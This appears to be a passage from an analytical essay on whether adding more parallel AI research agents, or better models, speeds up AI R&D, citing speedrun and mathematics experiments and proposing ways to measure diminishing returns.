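Agents have done better on research tasks with a numerical target. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat a human baseline on automatic scores. In one, by Wen and colleagues, parallel agents improved a method for training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The result suggests that some AI safety research questions suit many parallel agents, but here too the outcome was a number that a program could check.

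Even a numerical target doesn't guarantee much progress on a task people have already worked on intensively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the human effort at roughly 16 hours per 1% of speed-up, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that was already highly optimised, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots that so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, running more agents of the same ability would find the easy improvements sooner but wouldn't reach the harder ones.

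### Better models and better questions

Proponents can reply that the models will improve, and a better model raises the output of every copy even if λ stays low. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply, roughly, that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would be equivalent to between 11 and 120 times as many copies. The underlying estimate is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks, so even this wide range may miss the true value.

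In the experiments, four models solved none of the Erdős conjectures at a budget that let GPT-6 Astra solve two. On the Heilbronn triangles, a very small model did not catch up with much larger ones even with ten times as many proposals. Forecasts that rely on better models therefore have more support than forecasts that rely on more copies.

The same figures suggest what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. In the model, the return to capability equals the value of a point, measured in copies, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With the most favourable value for a point, that share would have to be about half for the return to reach 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that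 the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Copies of better models may also duplicate less of each other's work. Trammell writes that copies of current models have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by retraining copies in different ways.

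Another reply is that agents can learn to restate problems as well as solve them. They have done this in a limited way, as when an agent on EinsteinArena doubled the resolution of a step function, but choosing a finer grid is much easier than choosing a worthwhile question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only the ability to solve problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received their questions from people and still failed to change course when an approach wasn't working. Those results cover only a few runs with models from mid-2026, so they don't show that later agents will have the same weakness.

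To measure the effect of numbers directly, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what population size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The period has to be the same for every group because the problem gets harder as a group advances, and a long experiment would mix that effect with the effect of duplicated work. Results from program search suggest repeating each size many times, since single runs vary so much, and testing sizes close to those in the forecasts. As a quicker substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
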